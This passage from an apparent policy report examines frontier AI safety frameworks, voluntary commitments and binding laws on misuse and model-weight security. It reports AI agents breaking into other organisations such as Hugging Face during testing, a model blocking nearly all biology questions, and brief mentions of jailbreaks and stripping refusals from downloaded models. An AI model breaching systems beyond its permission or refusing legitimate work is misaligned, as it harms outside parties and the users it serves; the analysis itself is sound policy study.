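A framework consists largely of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "if-then commitments", which tie particular protections to each threshold. A model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, if it gives novices meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI then has to have both strong safeguards against misuse before releasing the model and suitable security controls while developing it.

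According to METR, all twelve frameworks include measures to stop people misusing a released model, and all except Naver's include security for the weights. But only five or six of the 16 White House signatories had shown any evidence of protecting weights. Companies seem more willing to promise to protect weights than to show that they do, although the two groups of companies only partly overlap and the dates differ.

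The frameworks mostly cover misuse that could cause a catastrophe. In METR's summary of the threats each addresses, biological weapons and cyberattacks appear most often. Child sexual exploitation appears only in Cohere's entry, and fraud appears in none.

The promises are often loose. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding for a young field. But a company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so known methods could make up much of the shortfall.

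Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. It was often unclear who would make the final decision. Such wording makes a promise hard to break, because a company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing.

Some frameworks omit part of the Seoul promise to stop developing or releasing a model if no measures can keep its risks below the thresholds. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks included conditions for stopping a release and eight included conditions for stopping development, while Cohere's included neither.

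*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that it often remains unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks, and that Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Anthropic's status comes from its own answer to a survey.

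### The newest outside rating

For the same index, seven experts graded nine companies on an American school scale, where an A is worth 4.0. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

These overall grades don't directly measure whether companies keep their promises. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and its 37 indicators include whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's survey. A company could lose marks on both without breaking any commitment. The experts also set their own weights for the indicators, so the grades depend on what each expert considers important.

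The index contains very little about security. The institute says it can't assess what companies invest in protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it. Instead, it looks at how companies assess their models' cyber risks, which mostly concerns misuse. In mid-2026, almost three years after the first companies promised to protect their weights, the institute had nine companies' documents and five companies' survey answers but still couldn't check whether the promise had been kept.

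There is more evidence on misuse, and it is mixed. Reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each for assessing risks, crediting their documented testing and use of outside testers. But no company had run a human uplift trial, like the one by Hong and colleagues, on the flagship model under review. Without such a trial, a company knows what its model can answer but has only indirect evidence of what people can do with the answers. The reviewers gave xAI an F for current harms, citing Grok's sexualised images of real people, including minors.

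### Promises that changed what companies did

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 standard for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4. Its framework required stronger protections once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this but couldn't rule it out, so it added classifiers against misuse and tightened the security of the model's weights. It might have done some of this anyway, but the written threshold gave it a reason to act before anyone had proved the danger, and gave outsiders a standard to judge it by.

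Anthropic's decision in 2026 to limit the Mythos model to selected partners also fits the idea of a threshold. The model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and could write code to exploit them. Limiting access was a measure against misuse, and it cost Anthropic sales to most of its customers. But the decision is harder to attribute to a voluntary commitment, because by then Anthropic had made its promise to pause depend on its competitors. It may have judged that a wide release would be reckless.

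Some companies have also acted on their promise to share information. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members share information about flaws that attackers could exploit, threats involving unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, and models' dangerous abilities. The agreement covers both security and misuse, but only where national security or public safety is at stake, so it probably excludes ordinary scams. In February 2026 the forum said that its members had shared such information, but it didn't say which members or what they had shared, so outsiders can't judge how much the agreement helps.

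OpenAI has done more about misuse than it has promised in writing. It published nine reports on malicious use between February 2024 and February 2026, but told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. The public reports are valuable, but without such a requirement, OpenAI could stop publishing them and not break its own rules.

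### Promises that companies delayed or weakened

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and then missed its own deadline for the final version, as Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, reported that May. The delay affected both problems, since METR's summary of the later, final version includes misuse and the security of weights. Finishing the document didn't prevent the Grok episode at the end of the year. For malicious use, METR's summary names cyber weapons and the same four kinds of mass-casualty weapon as Anthropic's threshold, but not sexual images. xAI could have followed its framework closely and still released the feature. The institute's reviewers also complained that nothing in the framework connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

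The most serious retreat has been from pledges to pause unilaterally if models became too dangerous. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped these pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic had replaced a commitment to pause with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

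This retreat affects both misuse and security. Under a firm promise to stop, a developer would have had to hold back a model if it couldn't prevent the model from helping to make a weapon, or if its security was too weak for the model it was building. Without that promise, the thresholds still determine when a company should add protections, but not what it should do if those protections fall short.

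The Seoul text made no exception for what competitors do, though there is a reasonable argument for making the promise conditional on it. If only the most careful developer pauses, a company with weaker safeguards may still build a model with the same dangerous abilities. But conditional promises can also undermine each other. If two companies may each relax their safeguards when the other does, a lapse by one is enough to release both from their promises.

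Revisions like these can also be hard to spot. Stelling and colleagues had already found in 2025 that some companies had weakened their frameworks without clear justification. They recommend that companies publish a log of changes and the reasons for them, so that outsiders can more easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. All three made this conditional on other leading developers, including those in China, stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify, and none committed to going first.

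## What do binding laws require against misuse?

A company that breaks a voluntary promise mostly risks embarrassment. Several laws now impose fines, but they focus on two kinds of misuse. In the European Union, California and New York, laws on frontier developers address catastrophes such as biological attacks. Other laws target sexual images made or shared without consent. Hardly any law requires AI companies to prevent fraud, so governments rely on prosecuting fraudsters.

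| Law | Who bears the duty | Attacks or misuse | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | Developers | Both | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers | Both | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
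| New York's RAISE Act | Developers | Both | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images | Toolmakers and professional users | Misuse | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
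| EU duty to mark AI output | Makers of generative systems | Misuse | The same | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Applies to older systems since 2 December 2026 |
| US Take It Down Act | People who publish images, and platforms | Misuse | Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission | Two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor; fines for platforms | Platforms' duty since May 2026 |
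| UK Online Safety Act | Platforms | Misuse | Ofcom, the media regulator | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher | In force |

### Developers' duties in the European Union

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A single article covers both misuse of these models and attacks on them. It requires developers to test the models, including by attacking them on purpose. Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces the article's other three duties, which are to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

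The duties began in August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The EU postponed several other parts of the Act in 2026, but according to the law firm Cooley, the start date for the AI Office's enforcement powers remained 2 August.

The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) provides the details, and companies may sign it to help show that they comply. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

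That chapter names four risks that every signer must examine: mass-casualty weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers, and loss of human control over a model. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers of capability and decides what is acceptable, leaving a safety margin. The company may not go ahead until it has reduced any unacceptable risk. Its safeguards must also withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning reasonably well.

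This resembles the Seoul commitments, and the company still sets its own limits. The main difference is that it must justify them to a regulator, the AI Office, in a report it sends before releasing the model.

The code's coverage of fraud and sexual images is much weaker. When signatories look for further risks, they must draw on a list of examples that includes child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. But the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A fairly weak model can make a fake nude from a photograph or write a scam, so a company can plausibly argue that neither is a systemic risk.

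The code is more specific about attacks than the voluntary commitments are. A signer must plan for at least disloyal insiders and about ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. These are roughly the attackers at the third of RAND's five security levels. The minimum excludes state hackers, but a signer must also plan for any other attackers it expects. It must either keep a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypt the weights, review access at least every six months and check training data for tampering, or use other methods that achieve the same objectives.

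The code exempts a model from all of this security work if at least one downloadable model is more capable, presumably because a thief gains little from a model weaker than one anyone can get for free. That makes sense for theft, but less for sabotage, because even a weak model can harm its users if it has been poisoned.

Signers also have to report serious incidents. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of weights), ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, fundamental rights or the environment. Harm to property could include a large fraud, which makes the reporting duty broader than the list of four risks. Each deadline is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time.

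The code also protects outside researchers who test safeguards. Signers must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is no riskier than one they have already assessed. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

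In the first test of the AI Office's new powers, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 for information about the tests in which their agents broke into other organisations. The case involves neither misuse nor an attack on an AI system. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

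The companies have a plausible defence. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Bloomberg's sources think the break-ins could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but some lawyers disagree. If the lawyers are right, the Act may also have little power over a developer that guards an unreleased model poorly, although signers of the code have promised to protect unreleased weights.

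### What the American transparency laws compel

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, secure unreleased model weights, and use outside assessors. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments.

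SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the safeguards. But a large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. This gives legal force to documents that companies used to write voluntarily. A company can still rewrite its framework, even to drop a promise to pause, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues had recommended a public log of such changes, and SB 53 comes close to requiring one.

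SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a mass-casualty weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The Arup fraud cost a fortieth of the $1 billion threshold, and all the AI-related losses that victims reported to the FBI for 2025 would fall below it even if counted as one incident. An attack in which a hacker directs AI agents and approves their main steps might also fall outside the definition, however much damage it causes.

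The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Companies have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A signer of the European code would have to report a theft of weights within five days, even if nobody had been hurt.

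As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows the Californian model. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The American fines are small for the companies concerned. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million under the AI Act, but at most $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue, for one violation of SB 53. Bad publicity may therefore matter more than the fine, and the laws make it easier to generate because journalists and rivals can compare a company's published framework with its conduct.

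### Toolmakers and platforms

The strictest duty to prevent misuse is the EU's ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Before the ban, the EU treated such images mainly as a matter of content, privacy and transparency, and no single law prohibited making them with AI (Euronews, 2026).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans selling or offering a system whose purpose is to make such images. It also bans selling or offering a general-purpose system if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. These can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and outputs. The provider must plan for foreseeable ways around the safeguards and correct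 the safeguards when it learns of misuse, so it can't simply blame the user for a well-known jailbreak.

The law is less clear about how good the safeguards must be. A service that received 100,000 requests a day to undress real people and blocked 99.9% of them would still make 100 such images a day. The law requires measures that match the state of the art and prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood, which might or might not excuse the remaining 100. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices do not cover the new ban.

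The ban also leaves out many of the pictures that caused the outcry over Grok. For adults, it covers realistic images that expose intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity, but not partial nudity that reveals neither. It would usually allow a fake picture of a colleague in a bikini, though other laws may apply. The ban does not apply retroactively to images from the winter of 2025–26.

The AI Office, rather than a national regulator, would now enforce the ban against Grok. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the AI Office alone supervises systems built on their provider's own general-purpose model and systems inside the largest online platforms, and Grok falls into both categories. National authorities have to pursue most small "nudifier" sites, which fall outside these categories. But The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that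 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban.

On the day the ban began, nine of the ten leading nudifier sites were still online, according to research for Green members of the Parliament described in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The one site that seemed to be offline was subject to Estonian law. One day is too short to judge a ban, but the result is consistent with the concern that regulators will find it much easier to reach companies based in Europe.

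The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep these tools from spreading. That may work better than pursuing each site, because the sites need customers, and a few large companies control the app stores and much of the advertising.

A separate European duty requires makers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way, which can expose fakes but doesn't prevent people from making them. The duty covers text, which the White House commitments of 2023 left out. Systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

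The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces these platform requirements.

The Act helps victims only once they know about an image, and it doesn't require anyone to build a safer image generator. At the rate the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated for Grok, a platform would add roughly 550,000 sexualised images in 48 hours. Only some of those would fall under the Act, but a removal rule still can't keep up with a tool that produces images that fast.

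Britain has acted against both users and platforms. Since February 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to create an intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody publishes it. Digital Watch, a policy news service, reported that the government was legislating against nudification tools, bringing chatbots under regulation, and planning guidance for internet providers on blocking sites that refuse to comply. The government planned to ban the tools by the end of 2026.

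Regulators responded to the Grok episode with existing laws. Ofcom opened an investigation of X in January 2026 under the Online Safety Act. Later that month, the European Commission opened its own under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the spread of illegal content. Ireland's data protection authority opened another in February. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) called the episode a crucial chance to test the existing European rules. California's attorney general also investigated xAI and ordered it to stop.

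### Prosecuting the person who misuses AI

Fraud is a crime whether the offender writes the email or has a chatbot write it. In the United States, wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers break-ins carried out with AI agents. Such laws don't have to define a frontier model, and they apply whether the offender uses an open-weight model or a hosted service. Prosecuting offenders also doesn't block legitimate questions, such as a virologist's, which model safeguards can do.

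But the police have to find the offender, who can hide behind stolen keys, resellers or a model run at home. Even if investigators identify someone, that person may be in a country that won't cooperate. Prosecuting the four people Microsoft named in the Storm-2139 case would involve four legal systems for one network. In the Cambodian scam centres, the police might catch only trafficked workers, since the people who profit don't carry out the scams themselves.

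Punishment also comes too late for some harms. A court can sometimes make a fraudster repay money, but it can't undo an epidemic or make classmates forget a fake sexual picture. Prison does little to deter attackers who expect to die. The case for placing duties on developers is therefore strongest for weapons and sexual images, and legislators have mostly imposed them there.

The European ban on sexual images also applies to use, but only by a "deployer", which the AI Act defines to exclude anyone using AI for personal, non-professional activity. A teenager at home who uses AI to make a nude image from a classmate's photo is probably not a deployer, so national criminal law has to cover that case. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing such fakes where this is likely to cause serious harm.

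### Suing the developer

US officials are also trying to apply older consumer-protection law to developers. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. Tech Policy Press reported that the states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Much of the alleged harm is to users themselves, such as delusions and dangerous medical advice. The allegation closest to misuse is that ChatGPT assisted violence or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different ages.

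These are allegations, and the one about misuse may be the hardest to prove. A state would have to connect the chatbot's answers to a violent act that another person chose to commit. The state might more easily show that OpenAI described its product as safer than it knew it to be.

The FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CBS News, the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It is using its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which could give voluntary commitments, even the White House Accord, some indirect legal force. If a company publicly promises a safeguard and doesn't provide it, the FTC can argue that the company deceived its customers.

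A company can avoid liability for broken promises by making none, which is an awkward side effect of deception law. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which are those that cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. In principle this could cover a company with very weak safeguards, but the agency would have to prove unfairness case by case.

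### Downloaded models and other gaps

The AI Act requires developers of open-weight models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks before they publish the weights. After publication, the security duties in the code of practice end because the weights are no longer secret.

As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines treat someone who alters a downloaded model as its new provider, with duties of their own, only if the alteration takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. A person who removes the safeguards and passes the model on will therefore usually have none of a provider's duties under these rules, though they may still be committing a crime.

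A similar gap affects image tools. The Next Web reported that the research group AI Forensics audited Spaces, small apps that people publish on Hugging Face, and found that only 3% moderated their own output. Hugging Face's rules already forbid non-consensual sexual images. The Next Web argues that the new bans target apps with a name and a download page, so banning one app leaves its underlying model available to the next one.

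The European ban can also apply to a general image tool without adequate safeguards. A Hugging Face Space with a text box and a button probably counts as an AI system. Model weights released on their own are harder to bring under the ban, because the AI Act distinguishes models from the systems people build with them. Lawmakers mentioned open-source releases only to say that what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider distributed the system. A developer who can't recall a model may therefore not have to do very much.

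The size thresholds also exclude other developers. An image generator can be too small for the rules on systemic risk and frontier models, and a company with less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from most of SB 53. Nearly all of these laws fail to cover fraud, even when the developer is large and runs the model on its own servers. The dating-app studio that used Claude to play its characters may have broken consumer law, but none of the frontier laws clearly required Anthropic to look for that kind of misuse.

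## Do voluntary security commitments address serious misuse?

Because binding laws leave these gaps, much of the protection against misuse still depends on what companies choose to do. Critics say the public shouldn't rely on companies' promises. These critics include the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research and advocacy group, and Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society and worked on technology policy in the Biden administration. The Trump White House and the companies that signed its Accord defend self-regulation. So does the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, though with reservations.

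Few defenders of voluntary commitments think they will be enough forever. In 2023 the Biden White House called its eight commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies meant to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Meta, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, both described the Accord as a start. The most satisfied reaction Basu reports came from David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, who said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. The dispute is mostly about how much the commitments achieve in the meantime, and whether they hasten or delay binding rules.

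### Promises about thieves

The simplest objection is that security commitments do not cover misuse. A company that promises to guard its model weights has promised nothing about customers who use the model to write scams. The objection is correct for commitments that deal only with AI security, such as most of the Coalition for Secure AI's work.

Help Net Security's *Why the “voluntary AI commitments” extracted by the White House*, a 2023 op-ed by the founder of an AI security company, extends the objection to security testing. The founder argues that each time a developer fixes a jailbreak, somebody finds another, so a promise to test a product before launch can't stop people from turning it into a weapon afterwards. He or she wanted companies to monitor their products continuously, perhaps with civil or legal penalties for those that stop.

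Other voluntary pledges do cover misuse. The Seoul signers promised to hold back a model if they couldn't keep its severe risks, including those from misuse, below a limit. The child-safety pledge also asks for real prevention. But voluntary commitments cover some kinds of misuse much better than others, and they give fraud the least attention.

A second reply is that developers can't prevent misuse without protecting the weights, since a thief with a copy escapes their other safeguards. This is a good reason to include security in any plan against misuse, but a company can protect its weights and do nothing else to prevent misuse.

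The documented cases support the critics here. The offenders used their own accounts, stolen keys, resellers or open-weight models, and none is known to have stolen a model's weights. *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) lists some headlines from Anthropic's September threat report. According to one, Iran used Anthropic's model to target US Navy warships. Another reported a possible attempt to make biological weapons, which Anthropic blocked. Better security for the weights would have made no difference in either case.

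This evidence is biased, though, because Anthropic can see what people do on its own service but couldn't see what a thief did with a stolen copy of a model. The evidence shows that guarding weights isn't sufficient, but we can't conclude from it that guarding them is unimportant.

The Accord, the newest American commitment, mainly addresses a problem other than misuse. Basu describes it as Washington's response to a run of alarming safety failures, and MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that those failures happened during research and testing, before the companies had released the models. They want policymakers to oversee the development process. That may well be needed, but it wouldn't stop anyone from misusing a finished model, and a government pleased with progress on safer testing could easily neglect the safety of released products.

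### Who pays for the harm

Companies may also have stronger reasons to prevent theft than misuse. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36*, written after the 2024 Seoul summit, warns that profit motives can erode safety practices even at companies with the best intentions. Pascal told NPR in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the American people bear the consequences when frontier developers make unsafe decisions.

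Suppose a company would lose $1 billion if its model weights were stolen, and a $5 million security measure would cut the chance of theft from 5% to 3%. The measure would reduce the company's expected loss by 0.02 × $1 billion, or $20 million.

The same company could spend $5 million on a safeguard that prevents $20 million of harm to the public. But the company would bear only 5% of that harm, perhaps through complaints and lost customers, so the safeguard would save it $1 million.

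| | Security measure | Misuse safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $5 million | $5 million |
| Harm prevented, on average | $20 million | $20 million |
| Company's share of that harm | 100% | 5% |
| Company's saving | $20 million | $1 million |
| Company's net result | $15 million gain | $4 million loss |

Both measures prevent the same amount of harm at the same price, but an executive looking just at the company's accounts would buy only the first. The second, a safeguard for the public, would pay for itself only if the company bore at least a quarter of the public's harm.

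Companies do have other reasons to care about the public. One is reputation. At the signing of the Accord, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "Safety is how trust is earned." Suppose a misuse scandal would cost the company $50 million in lost business, and the safeguard reduces the chance of one by two percentage points. That reduction is worth $1 million. If victims who sue would recover 10% of the harm, avoiding their claims is worth another $2 million. If the safeguard also reduces the chance of a law that would cost the company $200 million by one percentage point, that adds $2 million more. These bring the total saving to $6 million, just enough to cover the cost of the safeguard.

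However, these pressures work only when people notice the harm and connect it to the company. Someone who loses their savings to a romance scam may never learn that a model wrote the messages. Then there is no scandal or lawsuit, legislators have less reason to act, and the saving falls back towards $1 million. Fear of regulation is also a weaker incentive because a rival's scandal can lead to the same law, however careful the company has been.

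The Grok episode fits this account well. The images harmed the people shown in them, and xAI restricted the feature after an international outcry. That outcry was possible only because Grok posted the images publicly. OpenAI's conduct in September 2026 also fits. NPR reported that it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the Accord, while its agents' break-ins were headline news.

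Other decisions fit the incentive argument less well. Anthropic gave up sales when it limited its Mythos model to selected partners, and it annoyed paying customers by blocking nearly all biology questions on Fable 5. OpenAI and Anthropic both look for scam networks that few people would ever have linked to the companies. They may care about the harm, or they may value their reputation much more than in the example. Either way, the incentive argument implies that companies will spend too little on preventing misuse, not that they will spend nothing. Outsiders can't test this without knowing how much the companies spend.

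It might also seem to predict that companies do better on security than on misuse, whereas Wang and colleagues scored them higher on misuse. But those scores measure what companies disclose, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security. The $1 billion in the example also wouldn't include other people's losses if a thief used the stolen model to hurt them, so a company may spend too little on guarding its weights as well.

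Lawsuits could shift more of the cost to developers. Duball cites a Reuters report that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Plaintiffs in a class action also accuse OpenAI of breaking a Californian computer-crime law when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If they won, a developer would have to pay for harm to outsiders, but the ruling would be a limited precedent for misuse because OpenAI had no criminal customer to blame in that incident.

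The Future of Life Institute proposes changing the law to impose strict liability on developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems, meaning the developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. For somewhat less capable systems, courts would presume negligence unless the developer could show otherwise. The institute also proposes joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any one of the responsible parties. This would matter a lot in fraud cases, where the scammer has often disappeared but the AI company can be found and has money to pay.

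In the example, full liability would raise the company's share of the harm from 5% to 100%, and the safeguard would save it $20 million. But the company would then pay for all of the harm while collecting only part of the benefit its model brings to users and everyone else. It would have a reason to refuse a virologist's legitimate question, because it would lose very little by refusing and could owe a very large sum for a mistake.

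### Companies and models outside the promises

Voluntary commitments bind only those who make them. AGORA's copy of the Seoul commitments names just one of the six Chinese companies that US agencies later accused of distillation, Zhipu (now Z.ai). MiniMax joined afterwards, but DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and StepFun weren't among the 20 companies that had accepted the commitments by the end of 2025. Scammers who run models at home can't be expected to sign either.

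The promises are also vague about when a company should publish a model's weights. Ee and O'Brien traced this omission in 2023 to a disagreement between supporters of openness, who argued that it makes developers more accountable and lets many people help find safety problems, and others who worried about misuse. Ee and O'Brien add that companies have business reasons to favour either side, which makes it hard for them to settle the question among themselves. The Seoul commitments go a little further by requiring signers to assess the risks before releasing a model in any form.

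The best defense of these commitments is that the signers include the companies with the most capable models, where the worst dangers should appear first. How much this helps depends on what offenders do when a signer's safeguards stop them. Suppose 1,000 people want to run scams with AI, and 900 of them use services covered by a commitment. Safeguards stop 80% of the 900, or 720 people. If all 720 give up, 280 scammers remain, a reduction of 72%. If three quarters of the 720 switch to a model that no commitment covers, 820 scammers remain, a reduction of only 18%.

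Most fraudsters would probably switch models, because a weaker model can still write a good scam message. Losing access to a frontier model could matter much more to someone developing biological weapons, so commitments from a few leading companies may help a great deal there. This benefit shrinks as other developers catch up. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that helped Hugging Face investigate its break-in, is equally available to criminals. Its developer, Z.ai, signed at Seoul but had still not published a safety framework two years later, so persuading more companies to sign would not be enough.

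Laws can bind companies that would never sign a voluntary commitment, but in practice they have some of the same difficulty. Nine of the ten leading nudifier sites were still online on the day the European ban took effect. The Center for AI Safety suggests getting around this by placing legal duties on cloud providers and the companies that design and make AI chips. Every developer of a large model needs a lot of computing power, and few companies supply it, so these duties could let governments monitor developers that make no commitments. They would do much less about small models that people have already downloaded.

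### Promises without penalties

The Center for AI Safety also objects that promises are unenforceable and that companies can break them "without serious repercussions". Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the Accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A commentary in Fortune (2026) similarly complains that each company picks the thresholds and level of transparency for its own safety framework.

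A lot of evidence supports this objection, including the missing safety frameworks and the weakened promises to pause. The Seoul text sets no penalty for either.

A commenter on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, who described having experience with voluntary commitments in other industries, argued that breaking a promise makes a company look hypocritical to the public, regulators and its own staff. If the company used the promise to advertise a product, it may be liable for deceptive advertising, and if its shares are publicly traded, shareholders may sue. The commenter added that large organisations find it hard to get rid of existing teams and procedures, and that in many industries voluntary measures were the first step towards a law.

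Some of this has come true. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which turns a voluntary practice into a legal duty. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is examining Anthropic and OpenAI under its power over unfair and deceptive practices. But the four developers that weakened their pause pledges evidently found any harm to their reputations acceptable. Lawsuits over broken promises also require a clear commitment, and wording such as "may consider" is too vague to count as one.

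Defenders of the Accord put more weight on its outside auditors, whom the earlier commitments lacked. An auditor can see internal evidence that journalists and researchers can't, and its findings would be harder to dismiss than a company's own report. However, the first audit has no deadline, so there are no results yet to test this argument against. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told NPR he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". His colleague Shri Narayanan thought the Accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including to improve safety.

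Some of the signers want more than the Accord provides. Three months earlier, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, proposed an independent body with industry backing and federal oversight to set safety standards for frontier models and verify voluntary audits (Walker, 2026, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*). OpenAI wrote in a blueprint for a federal framework that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules.

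Several critics would accept such a body if it had legal force. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) responds to AI executives' proposal to G7 leaders that governments and companies share some of the oversight through common standards. It recommends accepting the offer, but adding government and civil society to the process and making the results enforceable. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise concludes that the Accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Both sides want common standards and outside checks, and they differ mainly on whether a company may refuse them.

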